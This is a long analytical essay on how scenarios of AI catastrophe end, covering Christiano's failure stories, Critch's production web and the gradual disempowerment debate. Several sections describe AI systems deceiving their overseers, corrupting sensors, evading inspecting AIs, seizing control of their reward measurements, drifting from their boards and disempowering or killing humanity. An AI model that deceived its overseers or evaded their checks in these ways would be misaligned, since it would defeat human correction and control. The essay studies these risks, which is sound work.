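He centred the story on a world that takes about three years to go from "kind of weird" to the singularity, the point at which technological change becomes too fast for people to follow. This felt a bit fast to him, since he guessed the transition would take between 3 and 30 years. A much slower transition would be significantly less scary, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems. He told a commenter that this was the main reason he expected a better outcome than the one he had written.

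In most of the variants Christiano sketched, failure comes earlier. An AI system might care only about its own training data, in which case it has to seize its own hardware but can leave the world's sensors alone. Or it might seek influence for itself, like the systems in Part II of the 2019 post. Such a system only has to stop people from taking back the resources it controls, so it doesn't need to make the world look good. Christiano thought these variants had more possible technical solutions, but that adding or hardening sensors would help much less. He was also a bit sceptical that society would be so competent and unified. He considered it likely that things would become "a complete mess much earlier", with AI systems openly committing fraud and theft while civilisation collapsed.

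Several commenters found such a complete and tidy deception implausible. Wei Dai expected something else to go wrong first, such as political factions driving each other insane with AI-powered propaganda. Christiano replied that the AI in this story is still aligned enough to protect most people from manipulation. Wei Dai also asked why safety researchers don't use AI to improve alignment. Christiano answered that they probably do, but that it isn't clear their work changes the main dynamic.

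Another commenter asked why an inspecting AI wouldn't expose the plan to earn a large reward. Christiano agreed that people would train some systems to explain risks to them, so the plan can't be one that people would recognise as bad once someone had explained every catch. It would have to depend on processes that people can't understand or can't afford to test. He also didn't think the AI systems were all on the same side. They compete constantly, as the marketing systems of two burger chains would, but many of them would benefit if people were deluded, and they might bring that about without explicit agreement.

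A third objection was that engineers would still understand the machines, since somebody understands each layer of today's complicated technology and reports would show how well each design performs. Christiano called this the key question. He replied that knowing a machine by its results is a kind of understanding, but one that worried him, because reducing the number of near misses may turn them into full-blown catastrophes.

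These replies show that the final breakdown could leave no trace, but not that this is likely. A huge number of competing systems would have to become able to deceive undetectably before any of them tried something that a weaker system could expose. In the comments under his 2019 post, Christiano argued that most plausible ways of corrupting sensors pass through stages with hints that a weaker AI could recognise. He expected this protection to fail eventually, but quite late.

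### How the 2023 talk ends

In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano described a spreading revolt that is much less tidy than the 2021 story, and he saw it as the single most likely route to catastrophe. Each AI system that joins in breaks down its own part of the world and takes control of the measurements that determine its reward. The systems have much the same goal in both stories, but people could probably watch the revolt happen.

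In the talk, Christiano also distinguished losing the ability to resist from losing control. Even in his optimistic futures, he said, there comes a point when AI systems acting together could disempower humanity, and what matters is whether they would try. A society could pass that point and still be fine.

An audience member asked whether AI systems might take over a single country first, such as North Korea. Christiano said he would be surprised by such an obvious warning, though he thought some crazy behaviour on a smaller scale was very likely. AI systems that would settle for controlling one computer for 30 seconds would produce local failures that could be a great source of evidence. The talk stops before any takeover, and Christiano hopes fairly mild evidence will be enough to make people change course.

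## How do production-web stories end?

In the production web, which Critch published a week before Christiano's 2021 story, a network of automated companies uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need, until nobody can survive. By then humanity has agreed on what is going wrong, but too late to stop the companies, whereas the people in Christiano's story never find out what happened to them. Production-web stories therefore end in a definite state, usually extinction, which people see coming, but no coup or attack settles the outcome.

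### From management software to depletion

In Version 1a, the basic story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning. Technology companies turn it into "management assistants", programs that read a company's accounts, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can manage employees directly and even resolve conflicts among employees. It spreads through nearly every industry, sometimes replacing chief executives, and companies that hold back become less competitive.

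The most automated companies also negotiate fastest, so they increasingly deal with each other. A small economy forms among companies in materials, property, construction, utilities and manufacturing. The manufacturers' robots can build almost anything from raw materials, a site, a few 3D printers and electricity. Together, these companies form a production web that can supply everything it needs. One of them develops an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management assistant. Within a few years, most companies in the web have replaced all their human workers, with very generous retirement packages.

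For a while people benefit, because the web sells them an abundance of goods at very low prices. Governments struggle to understand how it produces so much. Human-run banks are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies and leave no paper trail for auditors. The courts can't help either, because they judge competition cases mainly by whether a company is harming consumers, and cheap goods suggest that it isn't. The companies still have boards of directors, but the overwhelmed members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or "merely appeasing" it.

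Each company's objective is roughly to maximise production in its industry. More exactly, it is whatever a large, opaque network of parameters learned early in the software boom, when developers were training it to run a productive business. A productive business then still needed people as workers and customers, and this need for people is the implicit support for alignment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Once the companies no longer need people, less and less of what they do benefits anyone. The world gradually runs out of resources that people need but machines don't.

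Critch doesn't explain the depletion in detail, but ordinary prices could cause it. Suppose a hectare earns $1,000 a year growing wheat and $5,000 a year under solar panels that power factories. Whoever manages the land installs the panels. As farmland disappears, wheat becomes more expensive, which would normally draw land back into farming. But that only happens if hungry people can pay the higher price. People with no wages and no real claim on the companies' profits have very little money, so a famine could follow without any company intending one.

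### Why the ending stays the same

In version 1b, the first of Critch's two rewrites, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. The first product is a coding assistant, which some companies use to create negotiating software. A management assistant comes later. In version 1c, the banks keep up by automating themselves, and regulators demand regular reports on what the companies spend, why, and how society benefits. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. Both versions end with the same depletion as 1a, described in the same words.

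All the versions involve a robust agent-agnostic process, Critch's term for a process that continues no matter which people, companies or machines carry out its steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person gets distracted, the others keep going and that person catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the group will still arrive if the leaders and followers swap places. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may even find it easier to talk the whole group out of going than to stop that friend alone.

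Competitive pressure to produce drives the production web. If a court broke up the largest company in the web, its customers would go to a competitor with the same reasons to automate, and the story would continue after a delay of a few months. Much the same would happen if nobody had founded the company that sold the first management assistant, or if a different country had been the first to relax its rules. A historian could name whoever took each step, but somebody else would have taken it soon afterwards, so the story has no villain and no single act that decides the outcome.

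In Critch's view, it is correct to say both that many agents destroyed humanity together, each playing a significant part, and that competition gradually excluded people from control and then from existence. He thinks the first description suggests that developers could give AI systems strong preferences against human extinction, and the second that societies could reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level. Some robust processes might even protect people, such as a market in which regulators compete to find good ways of controlling AI.

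A robust process can also end in a climactic event. In Critch's "flash war", two countries have systems that detect attacks, and each deters the other by promising to annihilate it in response. A system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone, whether the machines retaliate automatically or misinformed officials give the order. As in the production web, nobody is a villain, but the malfunction settles the outcome on a particular day, whereas the production web unfolds through a long series of purchases, contracts and layoffs.

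Even version 1d, which moves much faster, ends the same way. A company releases software that lets anyone create a decentralised autonomous organisation, a program that makes business deals on its own. By day 150, these programs have deals with almost every major company. By the end of the first year, they are building 100,000 free houses a day and giving homeowners cars and yachts to keep them from pressing for regulation. Early in the second year, they persuade every nuclear power to disarm, partly by sending lethal drones to visit some of the leaders. This is as close as any of the 2021 versions comes to a climactic event, and a reader might well call it a coup, but the public celebrates the disarmament as the end of the nuclear threat. Factories that build more factories then spread across the Earth, and people lose what they need to live.

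Several variants by a single author are weak evidence that the ending is robust. In all of them, the companies' software stops serving the people who own it, and governments never act together in time. Changing either assumption might well change the ending.

### Recognition after the power to act has gone

In all the 2021 versions, people eventually realise "with collective certainty" that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then, the companies' facilities are too widespread, too well defended and too closely tied to basic needs for people to stop them. People could have intervened earlier but didn't agree that they should, and each delay gave the companies more time to become indispensable. The companies' cheap goods made agreement harder, because anyone calling for a shutdown was asking people to give up a visible benefit to avoid a danger nobody could prove.

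In Version 1c, "unable" seems to mean partly that shutting down the web would do too much harm. Before the general realisation, some people ask their governments to shut it down and return to an economy run by humans. The governments find no way to do this without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them to survive, so they don't. A government that could win such a war but won't fight it still has a choice, however terrible. At this stage, refusing is quite reasonable, because the war would certainly kill people and the web has not yet clearly harmed anyone.

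The governments might have thought the war worth fighting if they had known that the alternative was extinction, but by the time they know, they may be unable to win. Critch leaves unclear whether they could. An attack on a well-defended facility might fail, or it might succeed and leave the attackers without food, because the same companies supply it. In the second case, people could still stop the web, but many would die as a result. A reader who thinks humanity would accept those deaths to avoid extinction will place the last chance of recovery later than one who doesn't.

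### Would companies that obey their owners do this?

Critch credits Scott Alexander with the term "ascended economy", which means a self-contained network of companies that comes to disregard human values. Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Ascended Economy?* (2016) imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company exists to make a profit, but the people who work there also have aims of their own. It then replaces its inventor with an algorithm that optimises battery design, its employees with robots and its chief executive with a superintelligent program. Each replacement is good for profits and removes someone who cared about something other than profit.

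The shareholders are still there, though, and Christiano asked in the comments under Critch's post how they lose out. He argued that a company aligned with its shareholders would also automate fully, join the web and produce as efficiently as it could, then give shareholders the proceeds or use the money as they wished. Competition explains why companies produce and invest a lot, he argued, but not what society does with the results. He also asked why an aligned AI chief executive wouldn't tell the board where things were heading. If food and oxygen ran short, aligned systems would presumably work as hard to secure them as they had to build factories.

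Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees and that boards would give it up a little at a time. At first, an AI chief executive meets regularly with its board to check that it is doing what the members want. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without consulting it. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the members' wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but none manages to negotiate a halt, partly because antitrust law discourages such agreements.

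Christiano rejected the view that such a system was only slightly misaligned. He considered an AI that keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting from what they really want to be a central example of what alignment research is meant to prevent. The systems in the story know they could do much better for their owners, but they don't care. Critch said he would have called them "imperfectly aligned" but was willing to say "misaligned".

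They also disagreed about how costly it is to look after people. Christiano gave an example in which the average investor saves 99% of income and someone with human needs saves 95%. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he said, the second investor's share of it has fallen by about half. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the savings rate, the second investor's wealth grows by 10,000 to the power of 95/99, or about 6,900-fold, and the share falls by less than a third. Either way, the investor ends up thousands of times richer. Keeping people alive should therefore cost very little compared with what such an economy produces, and companies that do so should not be quickly outcompeted.

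Critch agreed that preserving human values would be only a tiny disadvantage in the long run, but thought that ignoring them could be a real advantage early on. He imagined two rival cultures that both want to preserve those values. In one, a group that cares only about efficiency emerges and makes the culture more productive. By the time that culture's leaders are worried, they have little power to suppress the group, and the rival culture has to allow a similar group of its own. Christiano asked why people who care only about power should do better than people who care about human welfare but invest just as shrewdly. Critch answered that people seeking influence would often find it easiest to copy or fund the efficient group. Christiano pointed out that this explains how such a group could spread once it was ahead, but not how it got ahead.

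Carl Shulman objected on political grounds that the United States and China control a large share of the world economy, and that they regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, the leaders would be told that carrying on would kill everyone, including themselves. Shulman thought that so few governments could probably reach an agreement, since their leaders' fear of dying would motivate them much as the fear of nuclear war has. He conceded that the two countries might still knowingly take enormous risks.

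This disagreement affects who could still have intervened, and when. If Christiano is right, a board with well-aligned software can change course whenever it likes, even after its company has automated everything. It loses that ability by installing software that won't respond to it, so the developers and boards who put that software in charge are the people who could have prevented the disaster. With a good enough alignment method, they could have done so one company at a time. If Critch is right, a single board can do very little, because it loses business to other companies if it insists on regular meetings. The boards or their governments have to reach an agreement, probably while boards still meet and somebody still understands what the companies are doing.

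Christiano has the stronger case about the ending, because an AI chief executive that lets its own board run out of oxygen is badly misaligned by any ordinary standard. Critch is more convincing about how a board might end up with such an executive, since each concession makes sense to the board that makes it. The owners of a purely competitive web of obedient companies would probably survive, although people who own nothing and have nothing to sell might not.

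### A version that stops before extinction

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of society-wide risks from AI, retells the production web story as an example of harm for which no one is primarily responsible. In this version, the automation improves the average quality of life in almost every country. The companies' software pursues a vague mixture of profit, size, market share and social status, which it learned by imitating human business leaders. At some point, the web goes from helping to doing harm, so gradually that the people in the story can hardly perceive the change, which eventually becomes "irreversible".

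The story nevertheless stops while people are still alive and deciding when and how to shut the web down by physical force. In the best case, they succeed and then go through decades of economic dislocation, deprivation and possibly famine. In the worst case, they fight a war against the companies, or die before they can organise a defence. If a shutdown is still possible, "irreversible" seems to mean that people can no longer leave the web and keep anything like their present standard of living. It can't mean that nobody can ever stop the web.

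Critch and Russell compare this dependence to that of ants that live on acacia trees. The ants lose the ability to digest any other food and end up protecting the trees that feed them. The fossil fuel industry is a more familiar example. People built it and now find it very difficult to shut down or even regulate. Both comparisons support the claim that the web would be hard to leave, but they don't show that people would put up with it once it was visibly killing them.

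### Critch's forecast from 2024

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) estimated an 80% chance that somebody would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) before the end of 2029. He gave a 35% chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die out as a result. He gave another 50% to a gradual handover that ends in extinction through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or a combination of them, which left humanity a 15% chance of surviving.

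He placed 40 of the 50 percentage points of risk from a gradual handover between 2030 and 2040, and expected the last survivors to die between 2040 and 2050. He commented that extinction can become inevitable well before it is complete. On this timeline, people might live for a decade or so after their last chance of recovery, some of them comfortably.

Critch published these figures in October 2024, and they were much higher than his earlier ones. In the comments under his 2021 post, he had given at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out. He gave about a 3% chance to a takeover by a single AI system or group. The two sets of figures don't cover exactly the same events, but the rise is large enough to show that they are weak evidence of how likely these outcomes are.

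The 2024 essay also adds people who accept the outcome, which nobody needed to want in the 2021 story. Critch expects between 1% and 10% of people to accept machines as humanity's successors, even though they foresee that everyone will die. He calls this attitude "successionism" and expects these people to gain power as the economy automates. Some of them hate humanity, some think of AI systems as its children, and others care only about goals they can reach before they die. After private conversations with hundreds of colleagues, rather than a survey, Critch had the impression that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, would be willing to cause human extinction for the sake of other goals.

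This partly answers Christiano's question about the shareholders. If the owners don't mind humanity's extinction, perfectly obedient AI can bring it about. The production web then has something closer to villains, though there is still no single decisive act. But such owners also give everyone else more reason and opportunity to resist. One commenter pointed out that people who strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power. They would lack agreement about the danger and the remedy, but in a slow decline they would have years in which AI could help them reach it.

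Critch proposes maintaining the industries that serve people and not machines, such as healthcare, farming and education, so that those industries have the money and influence to lobby for human survival. He co-founded a healthcare company partly for this reason. When a reader asked how people could keep that influence without economic, political or military power, he replied that they couldn't, and that they would have to hold on to some power over the economy from the start.

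### Starvation in the 2025 version

The latest version, in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), describes the depletion much more concretely. Robots become common from 2027, and many people come to think of them as friends. Some countries give robots the same rights as humans and later let them stand for office. In 2030, unionised robots join the workforce as legal persons. They soon make and buy most of the world's goods, and humans become a minority of voters. The shareholder problem largely disappears in this version because many robots have no owners to obey.

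In more and more regions, landowners find it more profitable to cover farmland with solar panels and other equipment for machines than to grow food. People protest, but they no longer have economic or political power, and the machines greatly outnumber them. Some turn to violence, and the machines kill them "as pests". Most of the rest die from starvation or other side effects of the machine economy within a few years of the world giving up agriculture. The fighting does not change the outcome because, as in the 2021 story, people resist after they have lost the means to succeed.

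Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through falling birth rates, which might be the quietest ending because nobody would die early. They wanted to cover futures in which most or all people are killed, which they consider more abrupt and more urgent to prevent.

They give no probabilities, and Critch does not seem to have revised his 2024 forecast. Other researchers have since made gloomy predictions. In an essay for the research centre Imagining the Digital Future (January 2026), a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* wrote that AI could be more likely than not to disempower humanity completely and drive it extinct, either quickly or gradually. Christiano, who had long expected a fairly gradual and safe transition, warned in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" that people would irreversibly lose control very soon, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s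 human extinction warning* (2026). Neither gave a separate figure for a slow economic handover, so their warnings are little help in judging whether Critch's 50% was too high or too low.

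## Where do gradual disempowerment essays leave humanity?

Kulveit and colleagues describe two conditions humanity might end up in. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but hold a shrinking share of influence. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't settle which to expect, and it has no final scene. In the essays that respond to it, the disagreement is mostly about how long relative disempowerment could last and whether it would be a catastrophe at all.

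### How societies could stop needing people

Critch's production web is a story about companies. Kulveit and colleagues extend a similar argument to culture and the state, which also serve people partly because they need people to function. Their version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), makes the same case.

People are both the economy's main workers and its main customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and the share of output that goes to workers has stayed at around 60% for over a century. If AI does the work, most of that pay stops, and so does the spending it supports, unless governments redistribute money on an unprecedented scale. People's role in the economy can start to shrink before AI can do their jobs well. A student who expects software to do the accounts in ten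 years has little reason to train as an accountant, and firms have little reason to train her, so there are soon fewer accountants and more need for the software.

Kulveit and colleagues borrow from evolutionary theory to describe culture, treating ideas, customs and art as competing to spread. Because culture has needed people to spread it, a cult that kills its members tends to die out. This has limited how much harm a culture can do to the people who carry it, but AI systems that write, recommend and read could remove the limit. An early example of culture spreading through machines is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can bring out similar behaviour in models from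 other companies. Sydney did little harm, but it seems to have lasted partly because machines reproduce it so easily.

The nearest precedent for a state that doesn't need its citizens is a rentier state, which funds itself with oil or similar income and depends less on taxing them. Its government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and pay less attention to everyone else. But it still needs people to staff its security forces, and they can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow it. A government with tax revenue from AI companies and an automated army would not need its citizens as taxpayers or soldiers.

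Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to rescue another, for instance by having the state tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, only moves the problem. Citizens who once funded the government would now depend on it, so it would gain leverage over them just as it lost its reason to listen to them. Giving citizens more direct power over the state has a similar weakness, because it exposes the state to whatever an AI-dominated culture has led them to want. Companies that profit from automation can also spend the money on lobbying and advertising, which makes it harder for either the state or public opinion to restrain them.

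### Rich, entertained and without influence

In the milder outcome, wages fall towards zero as a share of the economy, but people live well on investments or payments from the state. Output grows quickly, but less and less of it serves people. By the end, almost all economic activity might serve AI operations, such as building vast computing facilities to run calculations that people can't understand, towards goals that don't matter to them.

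Human culture could meanwhile be livelier than ever. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the cultures of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Artists from these cultures now have better tools, larger audiences and closer links with other tribes, but their cultures remain marginal within modern states. People might still write novels, perhaps for a niche market or partly to please AI readers, and have AI colleagues, therapists and romantic partners. Kulveit and colleagues concede that this is "not obviously bad in and of itself", but they worry that people would be less able to turn their culture away from something harmful.

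Government might also seem to improve, with less crime, less petty corruption and more efficient services. Citizens still vote, but the politicians they elect ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. The police can also predict protests early enough to prevent them.

Voters may not be able to reverse all this by electing someone who promises to. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, told Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in August 2025 for the 80,000 Hours podcast that he expects every politician to promise human oversight and none to deliver it, because slowing automation would leave the country behind its competitors. Frustrated voters would then choose somebody who made the same promise more forcefully. Elections could stop mattering without any party seizing power, because whichever party won would be under the same pressure.

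### How the comfort might end

The harsher outcome could start with AI companies outbidding people for land, energy and raw materials, the same kind of price squeeze that might starve people in the production web. Other things might be nearly free, including virtual worlds full of AI characters and drugs that keep people feeling good. People might be unable to follow the culture that AI systems produce, or AI networks might recruit them for ideological battles they barely understand. Governments might pursue only their own survival, under laws that nobody can read without a machine, and come to treat human decisions as a security risk.

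Kulveit and colleagues compare people under absolute disempowerment to cattle on an industrial farm, which live inside a system they neither understand nor influence. Since a farm feeds and houses its cattle, absolute disempowerment includes people who have plenty to eat but no freedom, as well as people who are starving. The well-fed captives may be no worse off materially than comfortable citizens under relative disempowerment. The line between relative and absolute disempowerment is clear for food but much less clear for freedom, because citizens whose votes decide nothing and whose protests never get started have already lost some freedom.

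The paper ranks the two conditions by severity without claiming that one leads to the other, but Duvenaud describes them as a sequence. He expects services and most goods to become much cheaper at first, and he thinks people might enjoy their luxury apartments for a long time while the machine economy keeps growing. The danger comes once that economy has doubled often enough to make some basic resource scarce, perhaps land or power.

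The scarcity could appear late. Suppose machines occupy 1% of the world's usable land and their share doubles every three years. After twelve years they have 16%, and most people have hardly had to move. Six years later they have 64%, and within another three years they need more land than there is. A long comfortable period is therefore weak evidence that the comfort will last.

Duvenaud imagines living through gradual disempowerment with his family on an acre of land, in what would once have been unimaginable luxury. Others start to regard the household as "criminally decadent", because the same acre and sunlight could support millions of virtual beings who seem more sympathetic or morally superior. In his version, people lose their land partly because someone argues that keeping it is wrong and others are convinced.

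He thinks people could lose their political freedom sooner. If everyone lives on a basic income from a fixed budget, more for one group means less for another, and he compares the recipients to baby birds cheeping for the same food. Perhaps 30% or 40% of people would be free to campaign full-time. A government that tolerated road blockades because most people had to be at work might decide that it no longer could. He concedes that the budget might not be fixed, since people could also campaign together for a larger one.

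Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025) is more pessimistic about human survival. He expects gradual disempowerment by default, even if developers solve alignment and nothing worse happens first, and he thinks humans are unlikely to survive it for long. He argues that competition among AI systems would not protect humans, just as checks and balances among humans do not protect monkeys, which survive because many people want them to.

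Mowshowitz also separates the time when everyone dies from the time when humanity is "drawing dead", a poker term for a hand that can't win whatever cards come next. He found plausible another researcher's estimate that an irrecoverable loss of control was one to five years away and extinction ten to twenty. On those figures, people could live for five to nineteen years after losing control. He explains well why people would lose their bargaining power, but says little about what would kill them, except that the resources they live on would be put to other uses.

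Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of influence "effectively irreversible", based on how past regimes depended on people. Even the cruellest regimes needed people, which left people some influence over them, and regimes that could not meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. A society that runs without people would not be constrained in these ways. This is a reason to expect the loss to last, but it doesn't show when the loss would become permanent. Most of the paper's descriptions of the future use "could" or "might", and its research priorities include finding the tipping points beyond which human influence is critically compromised.

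### Is the comfortable ending a catastrophe?

Kulveit and colleagues consider even the comfortable outcome an enormous loss of potential, since people would no longer be in control. The economist Tyler Cowen, whose response Mowshowitz quotes, asked when humans had ever been in control. David Manheim made a similar point in a comment on GideonF's *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (2025). He wrote that disempowerment implies losing control that people have now, and that nobody has properly defined that control.

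Mowshowitz argues that no single person or committee has been in charge, but that human preferences taken together have shaped most outcomes. Institutions often serve people badly, and when they do so badly enough, people rebel, stop cooperating or replace them. Under gradual disempowerment, people would lose this ability. This account gives control a usable meaning, since observers can check whether people still manage to change an institution that fails them. The standard is modest, because a population can meet it and still be a long way from choosing its future.

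Some readers doubt that the loss would be bad. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* argued that AI systems with purposes of their own might deserve a share of the future, much as children do. The commenter added that eighteenth-century aristocrats could have tried to stop industrialisation to preserve their rank, and few people today wish they had succeeded. Another commenter asked whether this amounted to surrendering in advance to whoever takes over, and replied that new rulers usually include themselves in their moral circle but may not include us.

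*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (August 2025), a critique of the paper, questions the assumption that handing decisions to AI is a loss. It argues that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that well-aligned AI might get people more of what they want than they could get for themselves, so refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake.

Cody Fenwick's *Gradual disempowerment* (2025), a problem profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, leaves the ending open. In the worst case, the most powerful institutions stop addressing human needs and humanity may not survive. Fenwick also allows for a future that looks like a utopia, where people flourish under benevolent AI management, and one where humanity willingly gives way to AI systems it considers worthy descendants. The danger in his account is that people hand over control unintentionally, in a way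 few of them would endorse.

Whether people chose an ending distinguishes it better than how comfortable they are in it. Two societies could be equally rich, happy and dependent on AI, one because its citizens had debated and chosen the arrangement, the other because each company and ministry had automated a little more every year. But if the arrangement turned out badly, the citizens who chose it would be just as stuck unless they had kept a way to reverse it. Duvenaud similarly argues for keeping control for now, because people who are still in charge can decide to create a future full of AI beings if it really is wonderful, so they don't need to settle the moral question first.

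### Could people live on what they own?

Retirees already live without working, on savings, pensions and investments. Most don't worry that younger, stronger people will take their houses, because the law protects them. Perhaps all of humanity could retire in the same way, with laws protecting its property from far more powerful AI systems.

The August critique supports this with an argument about income. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If they earn wages, these may fall to the cost of running an AI, since companies can quickly make more computing power. And if AI wages stay high, governments can tax them at more than 50% and give people the money. Most of the income would still go to the small fraction of people who own a lot, so those with no investments would have to rely on money from the tax.

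The best-known reply is Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), which Kulveit and colleagues cite. Before the Industrial Revolution, landed aristocrats owned nearly all the capital in most societies and controlled politics. Industrialisation needed huge investments, which should have put them in a perfect position to profit. Yet within 100 to 200 years they were minor players at best, and in many countries the change was peaceful.

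Millidge gives several reasons for the landowners' decline. Wealth moved from land into factories and railways, which earned far more and which landowners didn't understand. Buying a share of everything wouldn't have saved them, because most of the growth came from new firms, many of which started with a small loan and then reinvested their own profits. A landlord could charge a farmer nearly everything a field produced, since both knew what it would yield, but only the industrialist knew what a factory on the same field might earn, so some of the gains always went to newcomers.

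If 1% of the established owners' share passes to newcomers in each round of investment, the owners have half of the economy left after 69 rounds. Millidge guesses that established owners today capture less than half of new value. If they lost half of their share in every round, they would be down to 3% after five. Faster growth also makes the rounds shorter. Yet the economy may grow so much that the owners become far richer while their share approaches zero. Millidge expects most people to experience the change this way, over many decades or even centuries.

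This arithmetic assumes that people never regain any of the share they lose. Suppose they lose 10% of their share in each round, but 1% of the AI systems' share returns to them through taxes, trade or gifts. The human share then settles at about 9%, where the two flows balance. In an economy a thousand times the size of today's, that would be about ninety times what the world now produces. Millidge himself expects human political power on Earth to outlast human economic power, and welfare payments to continue. The argument is strong evidence that people won't keep nearly everything, but much weaker evidence that they couldn't keep a small, permanent income. Duvenaud, who also uses the aristocracy as an example, said that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't do this.

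The historical evidence is also mixed. One commenter under the LessWrong copy noted that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that people notice the families that survived and forget the French royals and the Qing dynasty. Nobles made up 3 to 4 million of Europe's 170 to 190 million people in the eighteenth century, and few of their descendants can be living off land rents today. Millidge adds that many descendants of aristocrats nevertheless live better than a powerful lord did several centuries ago. The example therefore supports relative disempowerment but gives little support to absolute disempowerment. It may even be too pessimistic, since industrialists and factory workers pursued their own interests. Another commenter argued that well-aligned AI would be like an industrial revolution in which the aristocrats had a share of the industrialists and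 workers devoted to enriching them.

Mowshowitz thinks it is a mistake to assume that people will keep owning the AI systems. He argues that the best way to pursue any goal will be to give an AI the goal and the resources and then set it free, so owners who insist on staying in control will lose to those who don't. The August critique makes the good counterpoint that an owner can let an AI run a business unsupervised and still collect the profits. Competition rewards people for giving up decisions, but it isn't clear why it should make them give up ownership. Millidge agrees that there is little direct economic incentive to build fully independent AI agents, and expects them to come from mistakes, hostile people or a gradual increase in autonomy.

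Ownership may not be worth much by then, though. Shareholders already have little hold over managers who know the company far better than they do, and they would have even less over AI managers who think faster and run businesses that no human understands. Millidge concludes that people could lose practical control for good long before they lose legal ownership. Whether such managers would still pay their shareholders depends on how well aligned the managers are, and Critch and Christiano disagreed over much the same question.

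Property rights also need someone to enforce them. Richard Ngo's *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (March 2026) bears on the comparison with retirees, though it isn't about gradual disempowerment and doesn't describe a final state. Ngo defines autonomy roughly as the ability to survive and pursue one's plans even when others are hostile. He points out that property rights rest on a commitment to punish criminals even when the punishment costs society more than the crime did. Retirees have property but little autonomy in this sense. They are safe because other people keep that commitment. Those people have parents and expect to grow old themselves, but AI systems would have neither reason to keep it.

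One of Ngo's examples also suggests how people could lose their land legally. A land value tax depends on what a site is worth, whatever its owner does with it, so a community centre would owe as much as a business on the same site and might have to close. Under such a tax, Duvenaud's family would have to sell their acre if machines could earn a fortune on it, even if the courts fully respected their ownership.

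### Everyone, or everyone except a few?

The August critique accepts that most people could lose their influence, but doubts that everyone would. A few dozen people run the American and Chinese governments and the leading AI companies. If alignment is solved, each of them can ask a truthful AI whether the current course will cause them to lose power, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. At worst, they could wait out the competition in a bunker and then claim whatever their AI delegates had won. The critic guesses that a future in which alignment is solved and every human still loses power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

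The same critic then tried to write the best story in which everyone does lose, and found it more convincing than expected. It has about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs and hundreds of firms selling AI products. People who let their AI systems pursue aims of their own some of the time get ahead of people who don't, and they adopt beliefs that justify it, such as that humans have no standing to judge an AI that wants to make paperclips. They claim not to care what happens in twenty years. Most of them prefer AI products that play down the danger, and they dismiss careful studies showing that these products mislead them. A sensible minority invests wisely and keeps some control, but its share shrinks every year. The story ends without people recognizing what they have lost, because their beliefs have changed until nothing seems to be missing.

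Most people would have no influence in either ending, so daily life might feel much the same. But the prospects differ, because a small group of rulers can change their minds, die or fall out with each other, whereas in the critic's second story nobody with power wants to change anything.

People could also keep control of the economy while few of them can improve their position in it. Scott Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument from the blog No Set Gauge that the likely result, if humanity survives, is permanent inequality. In this scenario, AI does all the work, including founding companies, so nobody can get ahead by working. Everyone has an equally good AI investment adviser, so all fortunes grow at the same rate. Somebody who starts with a thousand times as much as a neighbour will always have a thousand times as much.

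### A rich world with nobody in it

All of these endings still contain people. Kulveit and colleagues mention, as one forerunner of their argument, a possibility from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* that civilisation could keep growing but optimise away human consciousness. Bostrom called this a "Disneyland with no children", because nobody would be left to enjoy what the civilisation had built.

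Competition could produce this without anyone wanting it. If productive work doesn't require conscious experience, a system without it may work as well as one with it, and a system that spends nothing on play or pleasure may cost less to run. Growth would favour the cheaper system. Total output would be higher than in any other ending, but nobody would be left to recognise that something had gone wrong. Fenwick likewise lists gradual replacement by AI systems with no conscious experiences as one way the future could lose most of its value.

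An observer might not be able to tell this ending from a good one. Losing their home is terrible for the family on Duvenaud's acre, and somebody gains from it only if the millions of virtual beings that replace them have experiences. Fenwick thinks it is hard to be certain about the moral status of digital minds, and a society might have to decide who gets the acre before it knows the answer.

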